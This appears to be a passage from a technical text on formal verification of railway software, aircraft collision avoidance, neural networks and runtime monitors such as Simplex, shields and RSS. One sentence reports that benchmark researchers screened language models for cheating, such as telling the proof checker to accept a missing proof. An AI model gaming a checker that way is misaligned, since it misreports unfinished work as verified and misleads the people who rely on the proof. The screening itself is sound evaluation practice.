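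Software that other suppliers wrote without B provides a better comparison, because the same programs went through both conventional validation and proof. From 2010, RATP's engineers translated finished programs for Lines 5 and 13 into formal models and tried to prove safety properties of them. Bonvoisin reports that they found unsafe bugs that the validation phase had missed every time they did this, and fixed them before the software went into service. Replacing validation tests with proof also reduced the total validation work by roughly 25%. RATP is again the only source, and Bonvoisin doesn't say how many bugs there were.

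### Proved software that could not stop at the station

Lecomte (2021), in *The Big Picture*, describes a train control program that was "100% proved" but could not stop a train precisely at the station. The program met its specification, but the specification, which engineers had reconstructed from older, hard-wired equipment, was wrong. Lecomte attributes Line 14's success to the effort put into the whole system, not to the software proof alone.

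Event-B, which Abrial and others developed from B around 2000, extends proof to the whole system. A model in Event-B can include trains, track, drivers and software. It uses events that can happen whenever their conditions hold, rather than operations that a program calls.

ClearSy used this approach on New York's Flushing line, where computers drive the trains but staff remain on board. The main property, as Sabatier and Burdy (2013) explain in *New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification*, is that each train always has a protection zone that it can stay inside by its own braking. The zones never overlap, and they contain no obstacles or unlocked switches. The proof shows that every event preserves these conditions, for instance when a zone grows because the track ahead has become free.

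Sabatier and Burdy regard a "book of assumptions" in plain English as the main result, because experts can compare each assumption with the real railway. One example is cancelling a train's route. The signal turns red, and if a train is already close, the switches stay locked long enough for it to stop or pass the signal. The argument depends on the driver being able to see the signal until the track detects the train beyond it. But the driver loses sight of the signal slightly before reaching it, and detection starts slightly after it. A train standing in this gap is a problem because its driver can't see the red light and the equipment doesn't register that the train has passed.

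*Safety Analysis of a CBTC System* (Déharbe, Molinero Perez and Sabatier, 2017) describes how the Paris system Octys backs up its track circuits, the sensors that detect a train on a stretch of track. A broken track circuit reads "occupied", which is safe but delays trains. With the backup, a computer also tracks the trains, and the equipment that controls the switches treats a stretch as free if either the sensor or the computer reports it free. But the computer's information arrives late, so a stretch behind a fast train might become "free" before the next one became "occupied". The train would briefly go undetected, and a switch ahead of it could unlock.

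Let the front of the train enter the new stretch at time a, and let its rear leave the old one at time b. If the new stretch shows as occupied after a delay of at most Tmax, it does so by a + Tmax. If the old stretch takes at least Tmin to show as free, it does so no earlier than b + Tmin. The train stays visible if a + Tmax ≤ b + Tmin, or

Tmax − Tmin ≤ b − a.

The right-hand side is the time the train takes to travel its own length. This is shortest for a short train at top speed, so the system is safe if

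Tmax − Tmin ≤ minimum train length / maximum speed.

For a 75-metre train at 20 metres per second, for example, the limit would be 3.75 seconds. The old equipment's delay was about 0.2 seconds, so the limit was never a concern in practice. Déharbe and colleagues found that the values used in Octys satisfy the condition, but the specification documents did not include it. Anyone who later ordered shorter trains or a slower computer could have violated the condition without knowing.

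### Checking the track data

Metro suppliers write one general program and add data about each line. In the circular example, suppose section 6 lies between sections 5 and 7, but somebody enters next(5) = 7. When a train leaves section 5, the program checks only whether section 7 is empty, so the train may hit another in section 6. The proof obligations still hold, because they are about the line as the data describes it.

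A rule that every section must follow exactly one other section would catch this mistake, since no section would lead to section 6. Data validation means checking the data against many such rules. Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues describe in *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB* how Siemens did this for the metro in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where the proofs relied on about 300 assumptions about the data. One was that every switch has a default position, which is one of the allowed values. Atelier B could not deal with about 80 of the 300, so engineers checked those by hand, which took about a month of one person's work. ProB, another tool for B, then checked all 300 in a few minutes and found exactly the same faults. Ter Beek and colleagues report that in a separate Siemens test with deliberately corrupted data, ProB found four errors where the testers expected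 three.

Lecomte and colleagues say that on other lines checking time fell from about six months to minutes, not counting the time to write the rules. Most rules fit on a page, but some take ten, and independent engineers have to read and test them.

In December 2019 a train from Paris to Rennes crossed a switch at La Milesse, on a French high-speed line, at 165 km/h, although the limit there was 100 km/h. The control system had displayed a limit of 170 km/h. According to ter Beek and colleagues, investigators traced the wrong limit to an error in the system's data that earlier checks had missed. A rule could catch such an error by comparing the displayed limit with the geometry of the switch, but only if the geometry in the database is correct.

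### Why a metro can have a complete specification

Metro trains run on a closed track, so a train's position is a distance along a line, and engineers can list every place where two trains could meet. Only a few kinds of object matter, mainly trains, switches, signals and platform doors. Braking is a safe response to most kinds of uncertainty, so the specification doesn't need to cover every possible reason that a train's position becomes unknown or messages stop arriving. Cars on public roads have none of these advantages to the same degree.

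A train can brake safely only if it has enough room to stop, and working out how much it needs takes careful modelling. Sabatier and Burdy note that a slope can double the stopping distance. They also had to make assumptions about slipping wheels and failed brakes. Their specification is complete only for collisions, derailments at switches and speeding. It leaves out other ways passengers could get hurt, such as fire and electrocution.

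The method also suits only certain programs. The Roissy slides recommend it for logical software without floating-point arithmetic. Neural networks normally consist almost entirely of floating-point arithmetic, and they are trained rather than refined from an abstract machine.

### AI systems that write programs and proofs

Proof took about 27% of the labour at Roissy, according to the breakdown in the slides. About another 18% went into analysing documents and getting questions answered before there was a model. On the Flushing line, half the work was finding the right argument with the designers, a third was modelling and proof in B, and a sixth was writing and proofreading.

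AI systems can now do much of the proving. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. One task was to add two binary numbers and prove that the value of the result equals the sum of their values. A proof checker tested each answer and returned any error messages, and on most tasks a model had five attempts. The researchers screened for cheating, such as using a command that tells the checker to accept a missing proof. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus prove many obligations automatically, as Atelier B does, whereas in Lean the model has to construct more of the proof itself. The sets of tasks also differed, so the gaps between the rates may not reflect the languages alone.

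Models have also become better at supplying missing invariants, which Zhang and Mackworth had to devise by hand for their robots. In the DafnyBench benchmark, a model must restore the missing invariants and hints that the checker needs. Bursuc and colleagues report that success rose from 68% to 96% in a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that covers the same results, explains that 96% is the share of tasks that at least one model solved, while the best single model solved about 89%. In Lean, Yao's 2026 test found a success rate far above 27%, but it used different tasks and allowed more calls to the model.

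These benchmarks don't include B, and most of their tasks involve a single function rather than a train controller. Still, the remaining obligations at Line 14 and Roissy were the kind of work these systems now do, and engineers don't need to trust the model that wrote a proof because the proof checker verifies it. If proofs become easy to produce, engineers can prove more software and redo the proofs after every change.

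Someone still has to get the specification right. Ter Beek and colleagues expect language models to help with this too by turning railway documents into draft formal requirements. They warn that a wrong draft can look convincing and that people tend to trust it too much, so experts would have to review every draft. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their own specifications, they found a few that allowed trivial solutions because a translation had lost something or the human author had left something out. The abstract machine for the circular line has the same flaw, because a program that never moves a train would satisfy every proof obligation.

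## Proofs about trained neural networks

With the B method, engineers develop a program and its proof together. Training a neural network produces only its weights, so any proof has to start from the finished weights. For example, engineers have built aircraft collision avoidance advisers both as a lookup table and as a set of small neural networks, and researchers have tried to prove properties of each.

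### A table of advice for pilots

All large passenger aircraft carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration started work on a successor, ACAS X, to cope with crowded skies and drones. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes the version for airliners. Its designers estimated how likely each aircraft is to climb, descend or turn. A computer then worked out which advice makes a near mid-air collision least likely in each situation, while disturbing pilots as little as possible. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The results form a table of scores. In flight, software finds the nearest entries, interpolates between them and gives advice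 such as "do not climb".

Anyone can read the entries in this table, but no person wrote them, so the table falls between a rule-based agent and a learned one. Jeannin and colleagues call ordinary test coverage "hopelessly insufficient" for it, because the important decisions come from combining individual numbers. They independently worked out when each piece of advice is safe, proved their answer correct, and compared the table with it.

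Suppose an aircraft is flying level and another approaches head-on at the same height, with the gap closing at 800 feet per second. The pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). If the pilot responds at once and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft reaches this rate after 3.1 seconds, having climbed 39 feet. It takes another 2.4 seconds to climb the remaining 61 feet needed for a vertical separation of 100 feet. By then the other aircraft is about 4,440 feet closer, and it must still be more than 500 feet away. The advice is therefore safe if the two aircraft start at least 4,950 feet apart.

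Jeannin and colleagues wrote a general formula of this kind, covering all distances, speeds and types of advice. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. They proved that if every piece of advice satisfies the formula when the system issues it, no near collision ever occurs, however often the advice changes. The proof assumes that the sensors are perfect, that neither aircraft turns, that the other aircraft keeps a constant speed and climb rate, and that the pilot starts to comply within a few seconds.

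The comparison covered all 648,591,384,375 grid points of the table. With a three-second delay before the pilot reacts, 97.7% of them were points where either the table's advice was safe or no advice would have been. At the other 15 billion or so, different advice would have been safer.

In one of these cases, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while another, 1,200 feet above, descends at the same rate. If both continue at these rates, they pass each other's altitude long before they meet. But the table's advice is "do not climb", so the first aircraft levels off and the second comes down to its height. About 20 seconds later they are 67 feet apart vertically. The main cause was the table's poor estimate of timing, which the designers began to improve.

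The 97.7% figure is not a safety rate, because it includes hopeless situations and gives common and rare situations equal weight. But many of the 15 billion counterexamples may be harmless, because in the model the pilot follows the first advice forever, whereas ACAS X can change its advice a second later. The check also left out the space between grid points, where interpolation can select advice that is not the best at any of the surrounding points. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, object that earlier analyses severely restricted what the other aircraft could do. Their own proofs treat the encounter as a game.

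### The same task as 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft, and it advises turns. For a prototype, developers trained small networks to imitate the table because networks take up much less memory. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of 45 of these networks. Each network takes five numbers that describe the encounter and produces a score for each of five possible pieces of advice. Each network has 300 nodes between its inputs and outputs. Each node computes a weighted sum, as the bumper robot's network does, and then applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

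The inputs have clear meanings, so the requirements were easy to write as formulas. For example, the network must always output "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and must never output it if the aircraft is close and on a collision course. Katz and colleagues proved several such properties, including that small changes to certain inputs do not change the advice. Their networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could handle.

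Other properties turned out to be false. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a standard set of 186 checks of these networks. The original checks took between a few seconds and several days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47.

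These results are weaker than the theorem about the table. They establish what advice a network gives for a range of inputs, but not that an aircraft following this advice will avoid a collision.

### Bounds and splits

A very small network is enough to show how such proofs work. Let x be any number from −1 to 1, and let

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The claim is that y ≤ 1. The simplest method passes ranges through the network. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is true but too weak to prove the claim. The method treats the two ReLUs as independent, but both depend on the same x, so they can't both be 1.

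Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem, because y is linear on each half and therefore easy to check. If x ≥ 0, the second ReLU gives 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, the first ReLU gives 0, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

Every ReLU may need such a split, so n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, just as an agent's yes/no beliefs can in model checking. The 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

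Reluplex delays splitting as long as it can. It searches for a counterexample using the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities, and at first lets a ReLU's output disagree with its input. In a search for y = 1.1, it might start with x = 0 and outputs of 1 and 0.1. These add up to 1.1, but ReLU(0) is 0, not 1. Changing x to 1 repairs the first ReLU, but now the second should give 0. The solver keeps making such repairs and splits on a ReLU only when they don't settle whether a counterexample exists. In practice it can ignore many of the ReLUs. Researchers still build on the algorithm, for example in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which concerns the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

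Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools have since converged on a different method, linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It uses straight lines as bounds, which keep track of x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1,

which proves the claim without any split.

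Lines are not always enough. Take z = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − ½), with the claim that z ≤ ½. The second ReLU is subtracted, so it needs a line below it. The best choice is ¼(x − ½), which gives

z ≤ (x + 1)/2 − ½(x − ½) = ¾.

Branch and bound splits on the first ReLU and computes new bounds for each case. If x ≤ 0, both ReLUs give 0, so z = 0. If x ≥ 0, the first ReLU gives x and the line ½(x − ½) lies below the second, so z ≤ x − (x − ½) = ½. This proves the claim with two cases instead of four, because the second ReLU didn't need to be split. In a large network, good bounds can show that many ReLUs stay on or off throughout a region, and each such ReLU halves the number of combinations left to consider.

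### What the tools can handle

The 2025 competition compared seven tools on 25 sets of tasks, with networks of about 100 to 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had these results on some of them:

| Task | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Small pictures, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
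| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Small pictures, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its tasks let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are tiny by comparison and harder to verify, partly because they use more kinds of arithmetic than ReLU networks do. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both sets of small-picture tasks, left out the pictures easiest to verify, so those rows make the tools look weaker than they are.

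In the traffic sign tasks, each check tested whether the network would still recognise a sign after small changes to the pixels. One of the three networks was 96% accurate on ordinary German test images, but 43 of the 45 checks across all three found an altered image that the network misread. Average accuracy on a test set therefore cannot replace a proof about the worst case.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

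Most of these proofs treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but the chip that runs it rounds after each step. Even if a proof shows that y ≤ 1, the chip may compute 1.0000001. This rarely matters, but ACAS Xu chooses the advice with the lowest score, so a rounding error could change the advice when two scores are almost tied.

Kaulen and colleagues encountered this problem in the competition. Some counterexamples broke the specification on one computer but not on another, so they scored everything twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stronger claim, such as y ≤ 0.999. The margin has to cover the rounding error from every order in which the hardware might add the numbers. One of the competing tools, PyRAT, accounts for rounding when it computes bounds.

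The verification tools can also be wrong. One set of 50 tasks consisted entirely of false claims with well-hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but two other tools reported proofs of 12 and 18 of the false claims and received points for them under the strict scoring. A proof assistant's kernel would have rejected such proofs. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

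### The network in a closed loop

A proof that a machine stays safe must model the network and its surroundings together. The usual method starts with a set of possible states, computes a set containing every command the network could give in those states, then computes a set containing every state that could follow, and repeats this for each time step. The sets of states are called reachable sets, and each is usually a little larger than the exact set.

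Small errors can grow quickly. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and once a second a network steers it back by half that distance:

next x = x − ½x.

If the car starts within one metre of the centre, it is within a millimetre after ten seconds. But a tool that computes the ranges of the two terms separately finds that the correction lies between −½ and ½, so the next x lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The range grows by half at every step, and after ten seconds it extends 58 metres to each side. As in the first attempt to bound y, this happens because the calculation ignores the fact that both terms contain the same x. Better tools keep track of this link from step to step, but they can't do so perfectly for complicated motion.

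*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 closed-loop tasks. In one task, a network with two layers of 256 nodes controls a spacecraft for 40 seconds as it approaches another. The simulated runs looked stable, but the set of reachable states computed by the tool CORA "explodes over time", so CORA could neither prove nor refute the requirement.

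Another task is a small relative of ACAS X called VerticalCAS. It has nine networks of 100 hidden nodes, one for each possible previous piece of advice. At the start, the other aircraft is about 130 feet below and will be directly underneath in 25 seconds, while the pilot's own aircraft is descending. The requirement is to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the next ten seconds. CORA gave these answers:

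| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot responds averagely | Pilot responds in the worst way |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

When a violation happens here, the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally, so it is not a collision. The KeYmaera theorem about the table-based system holds for every starting distance and speed and for an unlimited time, while CORA's results hold only for four rates of descent, a four-foot range of heights and ten seconds.

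Training can make a network easier to verify. In a task where a robot drives around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network with ordinary training, but 2.3 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on sets of states instead of single points.

### Learned certificates

A proof for unlimited time needs something like the invariant and the ranking function in the hand proofs about the maze robot. Researchers now train networks to find such functions. A barrier function B assigns a number to every state and has to meet three conditions:

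- B ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B > 0 in every unsafe state.
- If B ≤ 0 now, then B ≤ 0 at the next step.

A system with such a function can never reach an unsafe state. A Lyapunov function is closer to a ranking function. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system runs.

For the car in its lane, the small network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the distance from the centre. This distance halves every second, so y is a Lyapunov function. If leaving the lane means being more than one metre from the centre, then y − 1 is a barrier function. For realistic machines, a suitable function may be too hard to guess, but training a network can produce a candidate. A solver then checks that the candidate meets the conditions in every state of a chosen region. As with proofs that language models write, the function's origin does not matter, provided the check is sound.

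In the 2025 competition, one set of tasks tested whether learned certificates met their conditions on common control problems with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 tasks, proving six and refuting six, so a learned certificate can't be trusted without this check. Another set concerned the stability of a small drone, and α,β-CROWN proved 68 of 80 claims and refuted the rest. A second network modeled the drone's physics in these tasks, so the 68 proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that network describes its motion correctly.

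### No formula for a pedestrian

So far, nearly all the inputs to be controlled have been quantities such as distance, speed and angle. For camera images, a formula would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and such a formula is hard to write.

Most proofs about image networks therefore use a weaker requirement called local robustness. The researcher takes a picture whose correct label is known and proves that the network gives the same label to every picture close to it. For the vision transformers in the competition, each of an image's 3,072 colour values could change by one step out of 255. If each value can go up, go down or stay the same, one proof covers about 10^1,465 images, far more than anyone could test. But they all look like the original to a person. The proof does not cover a different photograph, such as one in which the pedestrian is carrying an umbrella. The two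 transformers also labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and robustness does not improve that figure.

Language tasks have the same problem. The chatbot tasks used two small networks, one of which recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers generated rewordings of each question, turned each one into a list of 30 numbers, and asked for a proof that the network gives the same answer for every point in a box around these lists. The proof doesn't cover the much larger language model that converts the wordings into numbers, and an unusual wording may fall outside the box.

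### Contracts for perception

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) surveys work that starts from what the whole system must do. Nobody can define a lane marking in pixels, but it is easy to say that a car must stay in its lane and that its vision system should estimate its distance from the centre. A perception contract specifies how far that estimate may be from the true distance.

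Let the car's camera network estimate its position as x + e, where e is the error, and let the contract say that e is never more than r in either direction. The steering now uses the estimate:

next x = x − ½(x + e) = ½x − ½e.

The car's new distance from the centre is then at most ½r plus half the old distance. If r is one metre or less, a car that starts within one metre of the centre always stays within one metre of it. If r is 20 centimetres, the car's distance from the centre shrinks towards 20 centimetres or less. The proof does not involve pixels and works for any network that satisfies the contract.

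Mitra and colleagues point out that neural network verification tools cannot prove that a network satisfies a perception contract, because the contract compares the network's estimate with the true position, which is not an input to the network. Researchers have to check the contract against data from simulations or instrumented trials instead. Contracts can be more flexible than a single error limit, for example by allowing larger errors where they do no harm. For automated landing, researchers have also used contracts to find ranges of light and sun angle in which the whole system was safe.

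Another approach replaces the contract with probabilities. Researchers run the network on many labelled images and count how often it mistakes each situation for another. They put these frequencies into a model of the machine, and a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM computes the chance of an accident. Some studies also calculate confidence intervals, since the frequencies come from a limited sample. The result depends on how well the images represent real conditions and on how the model treats repeated errors. If glare from a low sun blinds the camera, the network may be wrong on fifty images in a row, but a model that treats errors as independent would give such a run a probability close to zero.

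A more cautious method starts by assuming that the network could give any answer. A tool then works out the weakest condition on the network's answers that would keep the machine safe. Developers can use this condition as a requirement for training and testing, or in a monitor that checks the network during operation.

A proof can also include a model of the camera. For an aircraft taxiing on the ground, researchers trained a second network to generate the runway image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The image generator and the controller together form one network with four meaningful inputs. In the 2025 competition, several tools settled all 60 tasks for this combined network, proving 59 claims about its commands. These proofs cover every image that the generator can produce in the given range, but they do not cover snow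 or a parked truck if it never learned to generate them.

Each method replaces the unanswerable question about pixels with a narrower one that people can investigate, such as how large the errors are in fog. They still have to answer it by measurement, as they did for the agents whose beliefs were taken as given in model checking. Such data is scarce. Newcomb and Ochoa's *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and found limited real-world validation.

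### From networks back to rules

Policy extraction turns a trained network into rules that people can read and tools can check. In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, a method that trains a decision tree to copy a network. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, that ends in an action. Small copying errors can lead the tree into situations that the network never encountered. VIPER therefore runs the tree, records what the network would have done in each situation that arises, and trains it again, giving more weight to situations where a wrong move would do more harm. The researchers extracted a tree for a simplified version of the video game Pong and proved that it never loses. They also extracted one that balances a pole on a cart and proved that it is stable.

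A tree for the car in its lane could have three rules: if x is above 0.4, steer half a metre left; if x is below −0.4, steer half a metre right; otherwise go straight. To prove that the car stays within one metre of the centre, a reader only has to check three cases. From anywhere between 0.4 and 1, the car moves to somewhere between −0.1 and 0.5. The second case is the mirror image, and in the third x does not change. The network would have brought the car to the centre, but the tree may leave it 40 centimetres to one side forever. The proof is about the tree, so it protects passengers only if the tree does the steering. If the network keeps steering, the tree only approximately explains what the network does.

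With recent language models, a developer may not need to train a network first. The developer states the requirement, and the model writes the controller as an ordinary program, along with a proof, as in the tests by Bursuc and colleagues and by Yao. The finished program runs without the language model, and developers verify it as they would a program written by a person. It is less clear how well this works for complete controllers than for single functions. Newcomb and Ochoa excluded studies of code written by learned models from their review.

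Both routes need inputs that can appear in a rule. VIPER's trees for Pong used the positions of the ball and the paddle, not the pixels. A program for a car can include the rule "if there is a pedestrian ahead, brake", but it still has to call a network to detect the pedestrian.

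## Checks made while the system runs

Verification tools can prove how a small network responds to distances and speeds, but they can't prove that a large one will recognise a pedestrian. Engineers can instead leave the network unverified and put a small rule-based program between it and the machine. This program passes on the network's commands as long as the machine would still have a safe action available afterwards, and otherwise substitutes its own. Engineers then need to prove only the small program correct. Luckcuck recommends such arrangements to stop a learned component's failure from spreading to the whole system.

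### A fallback that takes over in time

Simplex, a design from the 1990s, has three parts. An advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. A baseline controller is simpler, and engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe. A decision module checks each command from the advanced controller and selects which controller runs the machine.

The unproved controller can be a network, a complicated program or a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

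Such a system has to act while recovery is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes between admissible states, which satisfy all safety requirements now, and recoverable states, from which the baseline controller can keep the machine safe forever.

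Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and can brake at 1 m/s². At speed v it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so its state is recoverable if the wall is at least that far away. Ten times a second, the decision module goes through these steps:

1. The network proposes a command, for example to accelerate at 1 m/s² from a speed of 2 m/s.
2. The module predicts the state a tenth of a second later. The robot would have moved 0.205 metres and reached 2.1 m/s.
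3. The module works out the stopping distance from there, which is 2.1²/2 = 2.205 metres.
4. If the wall is at least 0.205 + 2.205 = 2.41 metres away, the module passes on the command. Otherwise the robot brakes.

At 2.3 metres from the wall, the robot can still stop with 30 centimetres to spare. If it accelerated for another tenth of a second, it could no longer stop with that margin, so the module rejects the command to accelerate.

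The robot is safe whatever the network does if three conditions hold:

- The robot starts in a recoverable state.
- From any recoverable state, the baseline controller keeps the robot in recoverable states.
- The decision module passes on a command only if the robot is certain to stay safe during the next tick and to be in a recoverable state at the end of it.

The proof is by induction, like the hand proofs about small agents, with "the state is recoverable" as the invariant. It doesn't refer to the network's weights, so engineers can retrain the network, or let it keep learning in service, without repeating the proof. But Hobbs and colleagues advise having some confidence in the main controller too.

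*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the proof's guarantee holds only if the baseline controller and the decision module execute correctly, so a fault that freezes the computer running both removes it. Collins Aerospace and its partners demonstrated the whole arrangement on Boeing's Deep Taxi, a platform for steering aircraft on the ground. When they simulated a defect in a learned component, the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The demonstration used a real platform, but it is weaker evidence than the proof because it shows only that the mechanism works for a fault its designers chose.

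### Finding the recoverable states

One formula describes all the robot's recoverable states. Finding such a formula may be impractical for a machine with many interacting variables, and methods that find one often leave out many safe states. A learned certificate that a solver has checked is one way to describe the recoverable states of such a machine. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) reports that earlier methods for deriving the switching rule ran into state explosion, and instead derives the rule one component at a time.

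The decision module can also simulate the fallback as the machine runs, instead of using a formula. If the simulated machine stays safe until it reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still, the current state is recoverable. This takes more computing during operation, and the prediction becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes versions that check whole sequences of commands this way and use a stored safe sequence if time runs out. According to the same paper, the switching rule is still limited by how well engineers can describe the recoverable states.

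### Shielding a learner

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, so the agent normally has to do something dangerous before it learns not to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed computing the safe actions beforehand. The designer supplies a safety property in temporal logic and an abstract model of the environment, which must allow everything the real environment can do. A program uses these to construct a game in which, each turn, the environment does something the model allows and then the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if it ever violates the property.

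The program finds every state from which the agent can avoid a violation indefinitely. An action is safe if it leads to such a state whatever the environment does next. The resulting shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield forbids only actions that could lead to a violation in the model.

One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second. When the valve is open, water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second. After each change, the valve must keep its new setting for three seconds. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Closing it could drain 3 litres, so the shield keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. The agent can still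 learn when heating the water uses the least energy. The game has 602 states.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the tank. Computing a shield took two seconds or less in every case where they report a time. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when the submarine must surface, without changing the score. Across the experiments, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones, although in one grid world only one version of the shielded agent found the best route.

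If a shield corrects an agent's mistakes before they have consequences, the agent may never learn to avoid danger by itself. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep this kind of shield on after training.

These tasks were small. The computation needed for a shield depends on the model and the property, not on the size of the learner. Two such tanks that shared a water supply and needed a joint shield could have 602², or about 360,000, combinations of states, and three could have about 218 million.

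Alshiekh and colleagues say the method's main drawback is that it needs a model of the environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) addresses environments where no model is available. In these environments, a shield can use only what the agent has experienced so far, so it can't guarantee protection from dangers the agent hasn't encountered.

### A safe following distance

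Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is a set of rules for driverless cars from the company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the common-sense rule that a driver must not hit the car in front. They assume the worst reasonable case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still accelerating. The minimum distance is

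d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind, w is the speed of the car in front, and ρ is the response time. The car behind accelerates by at most a during the response time and then brakes by at least b. The car in front brakes by at most B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The car behind speeds up to 22 m/s and covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres before it brakes. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres, so the minimum distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

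If the distance falls below the minimum, the car behind has one second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The rule is a kind of Simplex, with braking as the fallback. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the rules, explains that the rule reduces future safety to a condition that a car can check now. The rule applies equally whether the driving software is learned or written by hand.

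In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) proved the rule in KeYmaera X, the successor to the theorem prover that Jeannin and colleagues used for ACAS X. Their invariant is that the rear car's stopping point is never beyond the front car's. The proof covers every controller that keeps to the rule's limits.

The guarantee depends on the numbers, however. The next table shows what happens if a car follows at 56.5 metres, the car in front brakes hard, and one assumption is false:

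| What is different | Distance needed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.5 m | no impact |
| The car in front brakes at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 6.3 m/s |
| The car behind brakes at only 3 m/s² | 76.7 m | 11.0 m/s |
| The response takes 1.5 s | 73.4 m | 11.6 m/s |
| The sensor reads 56.5 m when the distance is 46.5 m | 56.5 m | 8.9 m/s |

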